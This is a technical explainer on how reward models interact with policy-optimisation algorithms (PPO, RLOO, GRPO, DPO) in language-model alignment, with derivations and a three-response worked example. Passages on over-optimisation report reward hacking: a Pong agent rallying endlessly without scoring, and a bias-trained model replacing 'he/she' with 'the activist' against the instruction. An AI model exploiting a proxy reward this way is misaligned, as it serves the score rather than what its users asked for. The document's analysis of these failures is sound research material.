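# Reward models and policy optimisation in language-model alignment: how the choice of one affects the other

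## The training problem: preferences, reward models and policies

Preference-based training comes late in the development of a language model. Developers gather judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better and use them to change how the model answers. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although the feedback may also come from another AI system. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists ChatGPT, Llama 3 and Claude among the models trained this way.

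The standard form has two learned parts, a reward model and a policy. The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which is higher for responses that people would prefer. The policy, a term from reinforcement learning, is the language model itself, treated as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. Policy optimisation shifts that distribution toward responses with high scores. The training algorithm determines which responses the reward model has to score and how heavily each score counts, so a reward model can work well with one algorithm and poorly with another.

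The method began outside language, with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The researchers showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. They fitted a reward function to people's choices and trained an agent on it while collecting more choices. With 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour, they taught a simulated robot to do backflips. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and added a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended it to general instructions with the help of about 40 contractors, who preferred the answers of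 the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Both language-model projects trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm of the same name (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

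### From preference pairs to scores

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. The labels can come from paid annotators, experts, another model or an automatic check of the answer. Ivison and colleagues also describe datasets built from votes on public Reddit comments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, lists the current policy, earlier versions of it, deliberately adversarial generators and human writers as sources of the rejected response, and notes that the choice of source determines which distinctions the reward model can learn.

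One reason to have labellers compare answers, rather than mark each out of ten, is that people struggle to make fine distinctions consistently when they give absolute scores. Ziegler and colleagues found this in early experiments, as did Christiano and colleagues with video clips. Christiano and colleagues also tested reward models that learned from comparisons against ones that learned from true scores. Those that learned from comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, but neither kind was consistently ahead on Atari.

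Turning comparisons into scores requires an assumption about how people choose, and the common one is the Bradley–Terry model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, each item i has a hidden positive strength p_i, and a judge prefers i to j with probability

p_i / (p_i + p_j).

Writing each strength as the exponential of an unbounded score, p_i = exp(r_i), and dividing through by p_i gives

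P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Chess ratings work on the same principle, as Christiano and colleagues remark: the difference between two players' Elo points estimates how likely one is to beat the other.

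Fitting the reward model is then a matter of maximum likelihood. For a prompt x with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, the loss is

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

averaged over the dataset. If the model scores the preferred response 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss on that pair is 0.31; if it scores it 1 lower, the loss is 1.31. Suppose many people compare the same two responses and 73 per cent choose the first. The loss is lowest when the gap equals the log odds of that split, log(0.73/0.27), which is about 1. So the score gap has a concrete meaning, the log odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other.

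The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. When they shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, because each response appeared in several closely related comparisons. Putting all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step prevented the overfitting and saved computation.

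The Bradley–Terry model simplifies how people compare responses. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labellers agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. If two labellers choose independently and every pair has the same score gap, that rate implies a gap of about 1.6 and a probability of about 0.84 that a labeller chooses the better response. Comparisons are therefore noisy even between trained people. Some of the noise is unrelated to quality. The plain model gives near-certainty for large gaps, but Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the better clip is, so they assumed a 10 per cent chance that a labeller answers at random. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case of a broader family in which a response has a distribution of scores.

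### What the pairs leave undetermined

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves these differences unchanged, so scores of 0, 1 and 2 can't be distinguished from 10, 11 and 12 using any number of preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and they prove that equivalent functions predict the same preferences.

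A score therefore has no meaning on its own. A response that scores 5 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 3 on another, because each training pair contains two responses to the same prompt. Developers set the overall level by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that answers written by labellers averaged zero, while Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled theirs so that the scores of the original model's outputs had a variance of 1. The shift is harmless, but rescaling changes the gaps between scores, which affects training once the scores enter the objective.

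### The objective and its optimum

A policy trained to do nothing but raise the score would end up giving whichever response the reward model rates highest, every time. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference policy, a frozen model that is normally the one training starts from:

J(π) = expected reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π_ref. The divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

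The penalty serves several purposes. The reward model learned from a particular range of responses, and Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. They also relied on it to keep the text coherent, because their labellers judged only style. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety among the answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that it also helps the policy retain abilities from earlier training.

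This objective has an exact solution, which a few lines of algebra produce. Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. Written as a sum over responses, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

The reward r(y) is the same thing as β log exp(r(y)/β), so both terms fit under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] ).

The quantity in square brackets looks like a probability distribution over responses except that it does not add up to 1. Call its sum Z, and divide by it to obtain a proper distribution:

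π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting this back in gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_opt).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π_opt. So π_opt maximises the objective, and its maximum value is β log Z. Ziegler and colleagues stated this form of the optimum in 2019, and Rafailov and colleagues later derived it in full and built DPO on it.

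The optimal policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. A very large β leaves the reference policy almost unchanged, while a very small one puts nearly all the probability on the highest-reward response. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward. Adding the same offset to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the optimal policy, because the resulting factor cancels in the rescaling. It therefore doesn't matter here that preference data leave this offset undetermined. The scale of the rewards does matter, because only the ratio of reward to β enters the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

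Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it sums over every possible response. The style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues used continuations of just 24 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but with a vocabulary of 50,257 there are more than 10^112 possible continuations. They estimated the optimum by drawing many samples from the original model and reweighting them, which takes too much computation once the optimum is far from the original model. Policies trained with PPO on two million samples fell clearly short of that estimate, and longer training closed most of the gap.

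### An example with three responses

In a toy example, a single prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, each response's weight is its reference probability times the exponential of its score.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward model's score | Weight | Optimal policy at β = 1 | True quality |
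|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.215 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 1.087 | 0.467 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.318 | 0 |

The weights add up to 2.326, which is Z, and dividing by it gives the optimal policy. C has the highest score, but B remains the most common response because it was four times as likely as C under the reference policy, and a score advantage of 1 multiplies C's odds relative to B only by e, about 2.7. The expected score rises from 0.6 under the reference policy to 1.103, at a KL divergence of 0.258. The objective is therefore 0.844, which matches log Z. A policy that always answered C would score 2 but have a divergence of log 10, about 2.303, so its objective would be −0.303, lower than the 0.6 of the untrained reference policy.

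The last column of the table introduces the distinction between proxy and gold reward, which underlies most of the difficulties. The proxy reward is the learned score that training maximises. The gold reward, which Razin and colleagues call the ground truth reward, is the measure of quality that the proxy stands for. In the example the two agree on A and B, but the reward model overrates C, giving it a proxy score of 2 when its gold score is 0. A labeller who followed the gold scores would choose B over C 73 per cent of the time, but the reward model predicts 27 per cent.

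Training at β = 1 raises the expected gold reward from 0.4 to 0.467, a gain of only 0.067, compared with 0.503 for the proxy reward. If the reward model had scored C correctly, the optimal policy's probabilities would have been 0.296, 0.644 and 0.059, and its expected gold reward would have been 0.644. The one wrong score therefore removes most of the improvement, and a smaller β would shift even more probability to C.

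Outside toy cases, experimenters can't measure the gold reward directly, so they use a stand-in. In one set of tests, Rafailov and colleagues treated an existing sentiment classifier as the truth, generated preference pairs from its scores, and measured how well each algorithm recovered the preferences defined by those scores. Many later studies use a large reward model instead. Human labels are also a stand-in. The summarisation models of Ziegler and colleagues beat human-written summaries in 96 per cent of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84 per cent on news articles, largely by copying whole sentences from the source. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. A reward model that fitted such labels perfectly would still have missed part of what the researchers meant by a good summary.

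### Where the responses come from

An error such as the one about C does most harm where the data are sparse. In the example, only 8 per cent of response pairs drawn from the reference policy compare B with C, but under the optimal policy at β = 1 the figure is 30 per cent. The reward model is therefore trained on few examples of the comparison it gets wrong, which becomes much more common once the policy is optimised.

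It therefore matters where a response came from. Responses produced by a policy are on-policy data for that policy, and all others are off-policy. Training is online when it uses responses sampled from the current policy as the policy changes, and offline when it uses a fixed set collected beforehand. PPO, the standard online method, samples responses, scores them with the reward model and updates the policy. DPO in its original form is offline.

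Older papers sometimes use "online" and "offline" to describe how human labels were collected. In the "offline" runs of Ziegler and colleagues, the reward model was trained only on labels of the original model's outputs, but PPO still sampled from the current policy, so the policy's training was online by the definition above. Collecting fresh labels during training made no difference in their simple style tasks, but it did in summarisation, where labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh labels in 64 per cent of comparisons on Reddit posts and 65 per cent on news articles. The researchers warned that results varied considerably between training runs. Christiano and colleagues had earlier found a starker effect in the video game Pong. When the reward model was trained only on comparisons from the start of the run, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score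 them, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

A reward model can also improve answers without any policy training. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from a fixed policy and keeps the one with the highest score. In the example, best-of-4 from the reference policy returns A 6 per cent of the time, B 59 per cent and C 34 per cent, while best-of-16 returns C 81 per cent of the time. Ivison and colleagues used best-of-16 to compare reward models directly. The method adds computation to every answer, because the model has to generate n responses to deliver one. Rafailov and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off at roughly 64 to 128 samples in dialogue and summarisation.

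Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model needs only to rank responses correctly, so any order-preserving transformation of the true reward will do, and they propose ordinary binary classifiers as an alternative to the Bradley–Terry fit. The argument holds exactly for best-of-n, but under the penalised objective the size of the gaps between scores also matters. If C's score in the example rises from 2 to 5, the ranking and every best-of-n result stay the same, but the optimal policy at β = 1 answers C 90 per cent of the time instead of 32.

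PPO and DPO both start from the penalised objective and aim at the same optimum. Given unlimited pairs whose labels followed the proxy scores, and a policy able to represent any distribution, both would reach 0.215, 0.467 and 0.318. Their results differ once the reward is imperfect or the data limited. PPO keeps sampling and scoring new responses, so an inflated score for C has more influence as C becomes more common. DPO learns only from the pairs in its dataset, so the probability it gives C depends on how many of those pairs contain C and which response their labels happened to favour.

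## How PPO and its relatives use a reward model

PPO and two simpler relatives, RLOO and GRPO, each take several steps of arithmetic to turn a reward model's score into a change in the policy's probabilities. The steps differ, so the same reward model can change a policy a lot under one method and hardly at all under another.

### One step of PPO

A language model writes one token at a time, and PPO treats each token as a separate action, but the reward model scores only finished responses. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, describe the usual way around this. The token that ends the response receives the reward model's score, and every token receives its own share of the KL penalty. For token y_t the share is

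−β log( π(y_t) / π_ref(y_t) ),

where both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the tokens written so far. Because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, the shares add up to −β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The total reward for a response is therefore

R(y) = r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

and its average over the policy's responses is the objective J from the previous section.

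In the three-response example with β = 1, suppose training has raised C's probability from 0.1 to 0.2. The penalty on C is log 2, about 0.69, so its total reward is 1.31 instead of 2. At the optimal policy, A, B and C all have a total reward of 0.844, so further training doesn't change the policy.

A total of 1.31 means little without knowing what the policy usually gets on that prompt. PPO trains a second network, the value model or critic, to predict at each token how much reward will follow. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the reward that followed it minus this prediction. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Because the score arrives only at the end of the response, the value model has to make its predictions from incomplete text.

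Most implementations use generalised advantage estimation, which replaces part of the observed reward with the value model's own later predictions. A setting, λ, controls the mixture. At λ = 1 the estimate relies on the observed reward, which is unbiased but noisy, while lower values reduce the noise but let in more of the value model's errors. Ahmadian and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and found that the training reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. They attribute this to the pretrained model they started from, which already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so noise is less of a problem than in the robotics and game tasks for which researchers developed these methods.

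### What clipping limits

The last part of the step is the update itself. For each token, PPO computes the ratio ρ of its probability under the policy being updated to its probability under the policy that sampled the batch. With A as the advantage, it maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If the advantage is positive, the objective stops rising once ρ exceeds 1 + ε, so there is no incentive to raise the token's probability further. If it is negative, the incentive to lower the probability ends at 1 − ε. The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. A good token whose ratio has dropped below 1 − ε still receives the full push back up. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, calls the result a pessimistic bound on the unclipped objective. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization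 for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as a cheap approximation to a trust region, a limit on the size of an update that an earlier algorithm enforced with costlier second-order methods.

Clipping limits each update separately, because it compares the new policy with the one that sampled the current batch, not with the reference policy. Take ε = 0.2 and treat each response in the example as a single token. In the first update, the clipped objective gives no incentive to raise C's probability above 0.12. The next batch comes from the new policy, so the ceiling rises to 0.144, then 0.173. It reaches 0.36 by the seventh update, past the optimum of 0.318, and 0.89 by the twelfth. Clipping can stop a few very high scores from changing the policy too much in one step, but it doesn't prevent a steady drift toward a response that the reward model overrates, because only the KL penalty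 depends on the total distance from the reference policy.

Clipping may matter little in this setting. Ahmadian and colleagues found that it affected less than 5 per cent of the loss per batch on average, and that removing it, if anything, slightly improved the reward.

### RLOO and GRPO

The value model is expensive. PPO typically keeps four models in memory (the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value model) and trains two of them. RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, does without the value model. It samples k responses to the same prompt, treats each whole response as one action, and uses the mean reward of the other k − 1 responses as the baseline:

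A_i = R_i − (sum of the other rewards) / (k − 1).

Leaving a response out of its own baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, also replaces the value model with an average over several answers to the same question. It subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

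A_i = (R_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Suppose the policy in the example produces the group A, A, B, C, with scores 0, 0, 1 and 2. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so the KL penalty is zero and each response's reward equals its score. The group's rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.829.

| Response | Score | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage | RLOO, all scores × 10 | GRPO, all scores × 10 |
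|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.00 | −0.90 | −10.0 | −0.90 |
| A | 0 | −1.00 | −0.90 | −10.0 | −0.90 |
| B | 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 0.30 |
| C | 2 | 1.67 | 1.51 | 16.7 | 1.51 |

Both methods push hardest toward C, the response that the reward model overrates. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the RLOO advantages by ten but leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, shows that subtracting the group mean without this division gives the RLOO advantages up to a constant factor of k/(k − 1), here 4/3. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two other differences in practice: GRPO usually puts the KL penalty in the loss as a separate term, whereas RLOO includes it in the reward, and GRPO usually keeps PPO's clipping.

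Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO with PPO on two datasets, using GPT-4 as the judge. With four samples per prompt, RLOO's summaries beat the reference summaries in 77.9 per cent of comparisons, against 67.6 per cent for PPO. In dialogue with the Llama model, the figures were 64.1 and 32.0 per cent. But that PPO model's answers averaged about 16 tokens, compared with about 61 for RLOO, so the result may reflect a badly tuned PPO run more than PPO in general. The researchers did not study over-optimisation.

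### What reaches the update

Three properties of a reward model affect these updates: the differences between its scores for responses to the same prompt, the scale of those differences, and its errors on text the policy generates. Accuracy on other text helps only to the extent that it generalises to the policy's text.

The reward model's errors on the policy's own text matter more as training proceeds. In the example, the share of groups of four that include C rises from 34 per cent under the reference policy to 78 per cent under the optimal policy at β = 1.

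Preference pairs determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant for each prompt. This constant does not affect RLOO or GRPO, because both subtract an average reward over answers to the same prompt, which cancels it.

PPO's value model has to learn the reward model's offset for each prompt. If four responses to a prompt score 10, 10, 11 and 12 and the value model predicts 0, all four advantages are positive, and the update pushes up all four responses. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard proof that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as it does not depend on the token chosen. At λ = 1, a wrong prediction therefore makes the updates noisier without biasing them, but at lower λ it can bias them too. When the prediction reaches 10.75, the advantages become −0.75, −0.75, 0.25 and 1.25, and the offset is gone.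 The PPO-max recipe in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) starts the value model as a copy of the reward model and trains it before the policy. This should help with offsets, because the copy already produces them.

Under RLOO, as in the objective itself, the scale of the scores matters only relative to β. If β stays fixed and the scores are ten times as large, the optimal policy in the example answers C almost every time. If the scores are a tenth as large, its probabilities are 0.470, 0.415 and 0.115, close to the reference policy's 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

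GRPO ends up somewhere else. With very large groups and the penalty as a separate term, training comes to rest where

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( r(y) / (βσ) ),

and σ is the standard deviation of the scores under the trained policy itself. Solving this numerically for the example at β = 1 gives σ = 0.683 and probabilities of 0.122, 0.422 and 0.456, whatever the scale of the scores. The division acts like a smaller β here. C becomes the most common answer, and the expected gold reward is 0.422 where the undivided objective reaches 0.467. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) reports a shift of this kind in real training. With a reward that included a bonus for diversity, normalisation moved the predicted resting point by up to 0.19, and policies with 9 billion parameters landed within 0.01 of the prediction for groups of four and eight.

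### Reward normalisation

The scale of a reward model's scores is partly an accident of its training, so most PPO implementations adjust it. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source implementations standardise the scores of newly sampled responses, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, before subtracting the KL penalty. PPO-max does the same with a running mean and variance, and also clips extreme scores. In both cases, β weights the penalty relative to standardised scores, so a value tuned for one reward model is more likely to suit another.

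Some implementations instead whiten the rewards of individual tokens. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) traces this option to the code of Ziegler and colleagues, which divides the rewards in a small batch by their standard deviation but keeps their mean. Token rewards already contain the KL penalty, so this version rescales the score and the penalty together and largely preserves the balance between them. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) notes that the value model then learns to predict whitened returns, so its outputs are no longer on the reward model's scale and can't be added directly to raw scores.

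Standardising over a batch weakens the signal when offsets differ between prompts, even though the offsets cancel out when responses to the same prompt are compared. Suppose one prompt's responses score 0, 0, 1 and 2 and another's score 10, 10, 11 and 12. The standard deviation of all eight scores is 5.07, mostly because of the offset, so the gap of 2 between each prompt's highest and lowest scores shrinks to 0.39. If either prompt were standardised alone, the gap would be 2.41. GRPO avoids this problem by computing a standard deviation for each prompt, but this creates a different problem.

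### Objections to dividing by the standard deviation

If four equally good responses score 0.01, −0.01, 0 and 0.02, the differences are pure noise. RLOO gives them advantages of 0.02 or less in size. GRPO gives them 0.45, −1.34, −0.45 and 1.34, about as large as the advantages that separated A from C. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small score differences whether or not they reflect quality. This is useful when they do, because low reward variance otherwise slows training, as Razin and colleagues prove.

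How much the noise harms training depends on whether it is random. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses GRPO with a grader that marks each answer right or wrong and sometimes makes mistakes. The expected gap in advantage between a good answer and a bad one is J/σ, where J is 1 minus the grader's false-positive and false-negative rates and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If half of a policy's answers are good, a perfect grader gives a gap of 2. One that passes 10 per cent of bad answers and fails 20 per cent of good ones gives about 1.4. This slows training, but training moves in the wrong direction only if J is negative. Random errors like these average out over many groups, but the error about C does not, because it favours the same response every time.

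Liu and colleagues object to dividing by the standard deviation even when the rewards are exact. They train on maths questions with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They leave out the KL penalty, reasoning that a rule-based check, unlike a learned reward model, does not lose accuracy as the policy drifts. If a policy solves a question with probability p, the standard deviation of its rewards is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it gives a question with p = 0.01 about five times the weight of one with p = 0.5, so the algorithm no longer maximises the average success rate. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) relates the new weighting to a different function of p, 2 arcsin √p, whose slope is steepest for very easy and very hard questions.

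Liu and colleagues also object that GRPO divides each response's loss by its number of tokens, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty it would in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. This favours long wrong answers and short right ones. They found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's formula does not include it.

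Their remedy, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions, which leaves advantages equal to RLOO's up to a constant factor. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, ordinary GRPO kept lengthening the responses after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO did not, and its wrong answers were much shorter at similar accuracy. These tests don't separate the effects of the two divisions, but the shorter answers are evidence mainly against dividing by length. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, in a small test of a 1-billion-parameter model on school maths problems. Dr. GRPO scored 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs and the standard version scored 0.526 in one, a difference no larger than the spread between runs.

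With right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation may do little harm because the standard deviation varies so little. In a group of eight, it is lowest when one answer differs from the rest (0.33) and highest when the group splits evenly (0.5), a ratio of only 1.51. If all eight answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero. With learned scores, the standard deviation can be much closer to zero, so division can greatly magnify small differences. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows this effect in a recommendation task whose reward was the share of people who had named an item. A list containing an item named by one person out of 40 could receive the same advantage as a list in another group containing an item named by all 40. One run diverged, with its KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Dividing by the standard deviation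 of the whole batch kept training stable, but dividing by each group's standard deviation still gave better results for a 2-billion-parameter model with a control on length.

### A noisy reward model in practice

*BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) tested GRPO with a learned reward for freedom from social bias, a quality that has no exact check. The reward model has only 0.1 billion parameters. Three commercial language models took turns to pick the most and least biased sentence from sets of four, and the researchers converted the choices into scores between 0 and 1. On text from a separate dataset, the scores matched an established measure of attacks on identity only weakly (rank correlation 0.47), though this was the best result among the six scorers they tried.

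Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, was then trained on about 21,000 prompts. PPO and GRPO used the reward model, while a variant of DPO used fixed pairs of good and bad answers. The main GRPO run sampled four answers per prompt.

| Benchmark | Base | DPO | PPO | GRPO, groups of 2 | GRPO, groups of 4 | GRPO, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD, toxicity (lower is better) | 0.0293 | 0.0222 | 0.0268 | 0.0243 | 0.0140 | 0.0124 |
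| RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity (lower is better) | 0.0282 | 0.0234 | 0.0262 | 0.0242 | 0.0198 | 0.0115 |
| BBQ, unbiased answers (higher is better) | 0.2750 | 0.2823 | 0.2996 | 0.2781 | 0.3123 | 0.3781 |
| TruthfulQA, accuracy (higher is better) | 0.3843 | 0.3941 | 0.3929 | 0.3868 | 0.3941 | 0.4137 |

With groups of four, GRPO did best on all three bias benchmarks, by statistically significant margins over DPO and PPO. Reddy and colleagues attribute PPO's weaker results to its value model, whose loss fell only from 0.251 to 0.213 during training. They also cite the standard deviation of the reward, which averaged 0.143 under PPO and 0.067 under GRPO, as a sign that GRPO was more stable. This evidence is ambiguous, because the standard deviation also falls when a policy's answers become more alike. If 0.067 was typical within groups, the policy improved even though GRPO was multiplying score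 differences by about 15, including those caused by noise.

The results for different group sizes are consistent with the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. With two responses, the advantages are always 1 and −1, however far apart the scores are, so only the preference between the responses affects training. That version did worse than PPO on BBQ and TruthfulQA. Reddy and colleagues conclude that normalising over a reasonably large group is the main cause of the gains. But larger groups also supply more samples per prompt and a steadier baseline, and the study includes no runs with RLOO or Dr. GRPO, so it can't separate the benefit of dropping the value model from the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

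The results also depended on the reward model. When the researchers replaced it with a scorer whose rank correlation was 0.38, the improvement on BOLD was about half as large, although the BBQ result hardly changed. Some of the policy's answers also exploited the narrow reward. For example, when asked to fill a blank with "he/she", the GRPO model wrote "the activist". Reddy and colleagues defend this as inclusive, but a reward that measures only bias does not reward following the instruction. On a second model, Llama 3.2 3B, GRPO again reduced toxicity the most, but its BBQ score fell from 0.487 to 0.472, a larger drop than under DPO or PPO. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few BBQ-style prompts.

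## How DPO replaces the reward model, and where one comes back in

DPO trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs with a supervised loss, and has no counterpart to the advantages and baselines of PPO, RLOO and GRPO. It needs only two models, the policy and the reference policy. It can do without a separate reward model because each reward function has exactly one optimal policy under the penalised objective. The reward can be recovered from that policy, except for an offset for each prompt, which preference data can't determine.

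### Deriving the loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the optimum of the penalised objective,

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and solve it for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log( π_opt(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z.

This looks useless at first, because nobody can compute Z for a language model. But Z is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Subtracting the reward of the rejected response from that of the preferred one removes Z:

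r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β log( π_opt(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − β log( π_opt(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ).

The last step is to put this difference into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in place of π_opt:

−log σ( β log( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − β log( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ) ).

This is the ordinary reward-model loss, except that β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) replaces the score. That quantity is the policy's implicit reward.

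In the three-response example at β = 1, the implicit rewards of the optimal policy match the reward model's scores up to a constant.

| Response | Reference probability | Optimal policy | Implicit reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.215 | −0.844 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.467 | 0.156 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.318 | 1.156 | 2 |

B's implicit reward exceeds A's by 1, as its score does. All three implicit rewards are lower than the corresponding scores by 0.844, the value of log Z. This offset can no longer be chosen freely, because the policy's probabilities must add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, each set of equivalent reward functions has a policy that represents it in this way, so the substitution does not exclude any pattern of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model allows.

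At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, every implicit reward is zero, and the loss on each pair is log 2, about 0.69. Each step then pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down, with a strength proportional to

σ( implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w ).

The factor that weights each preference pair in DPO's gradient starts at 0.5. It falls to 0.27 when the implicit reward for the preferred response is 1 higher than for the rejected one, and rises to 0.73 when it is 1 lower, so the pairs that the policy orders wrongly get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model's text degenerate.

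If a pair of responses has many labels and they disagree, DPO's loss on that pair is lowest at a finite gap in implicit reward. With only one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fisch and colleagues showed in 2024 that DPO's implicit rewards can grow toward infinity in this way and leave even preferred responses with almost no probability. IPO, a variant of DPO, keeps the gap finite by replacing the logistic loss with a squared one that pulls each pair's gap toward one half.

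SimPO, another variant, changes the implicit reward. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (Najafi and Fyshe, 2025) uses a version of it as a baseline. In that version, the reward is β log π(y), with no reference policy, and the preferred response's reward must exceed the other's by a set margin. The original SimPO formula also divides by the response's length. Without the margin and at β = 1, a 73 per cent preference for B would make B 2.72 times as likely as A. Under DPO, the ratio would be 2.17, because DPO keeps part of the reference policy's preference for A.

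### When DPO and reinforcement learning agree

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sets out conditions under which DPO and reinforcement learning reach the same policy. Labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model, pairs must be unlimited and come from the reference policy, and the optimisation must be exact. The reward model must also be able to represent the true reward, and the policy model must be able to represent the policy that is optimal for that reward. The last two conditions often fail in practice, and which method performs worse depends on which of them fails.

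DPO does better when the reward model is too limited but the policy is not, because it fits the preferences without passing them through the weaker model. Reinforcement learning does better when the policy is too limited. In a variation on the example, suppose B's true reward is 5, A's and C's are 0, and the policy can't tell B from C, so training can only scale both probabilities by the same factor. At β = 1, reinforcement learning with an exact reward model lowers A's probability from 0.5 to 0.018. DPO lowers it only to 0.105 and reaches an objective of 3.22 instead of 3.33. This is because reinforcement learning averages the rewards of B and C, whereas DPO averages how often they beat A, and B's win rate of 99 per cent barely reflects how much better it is.

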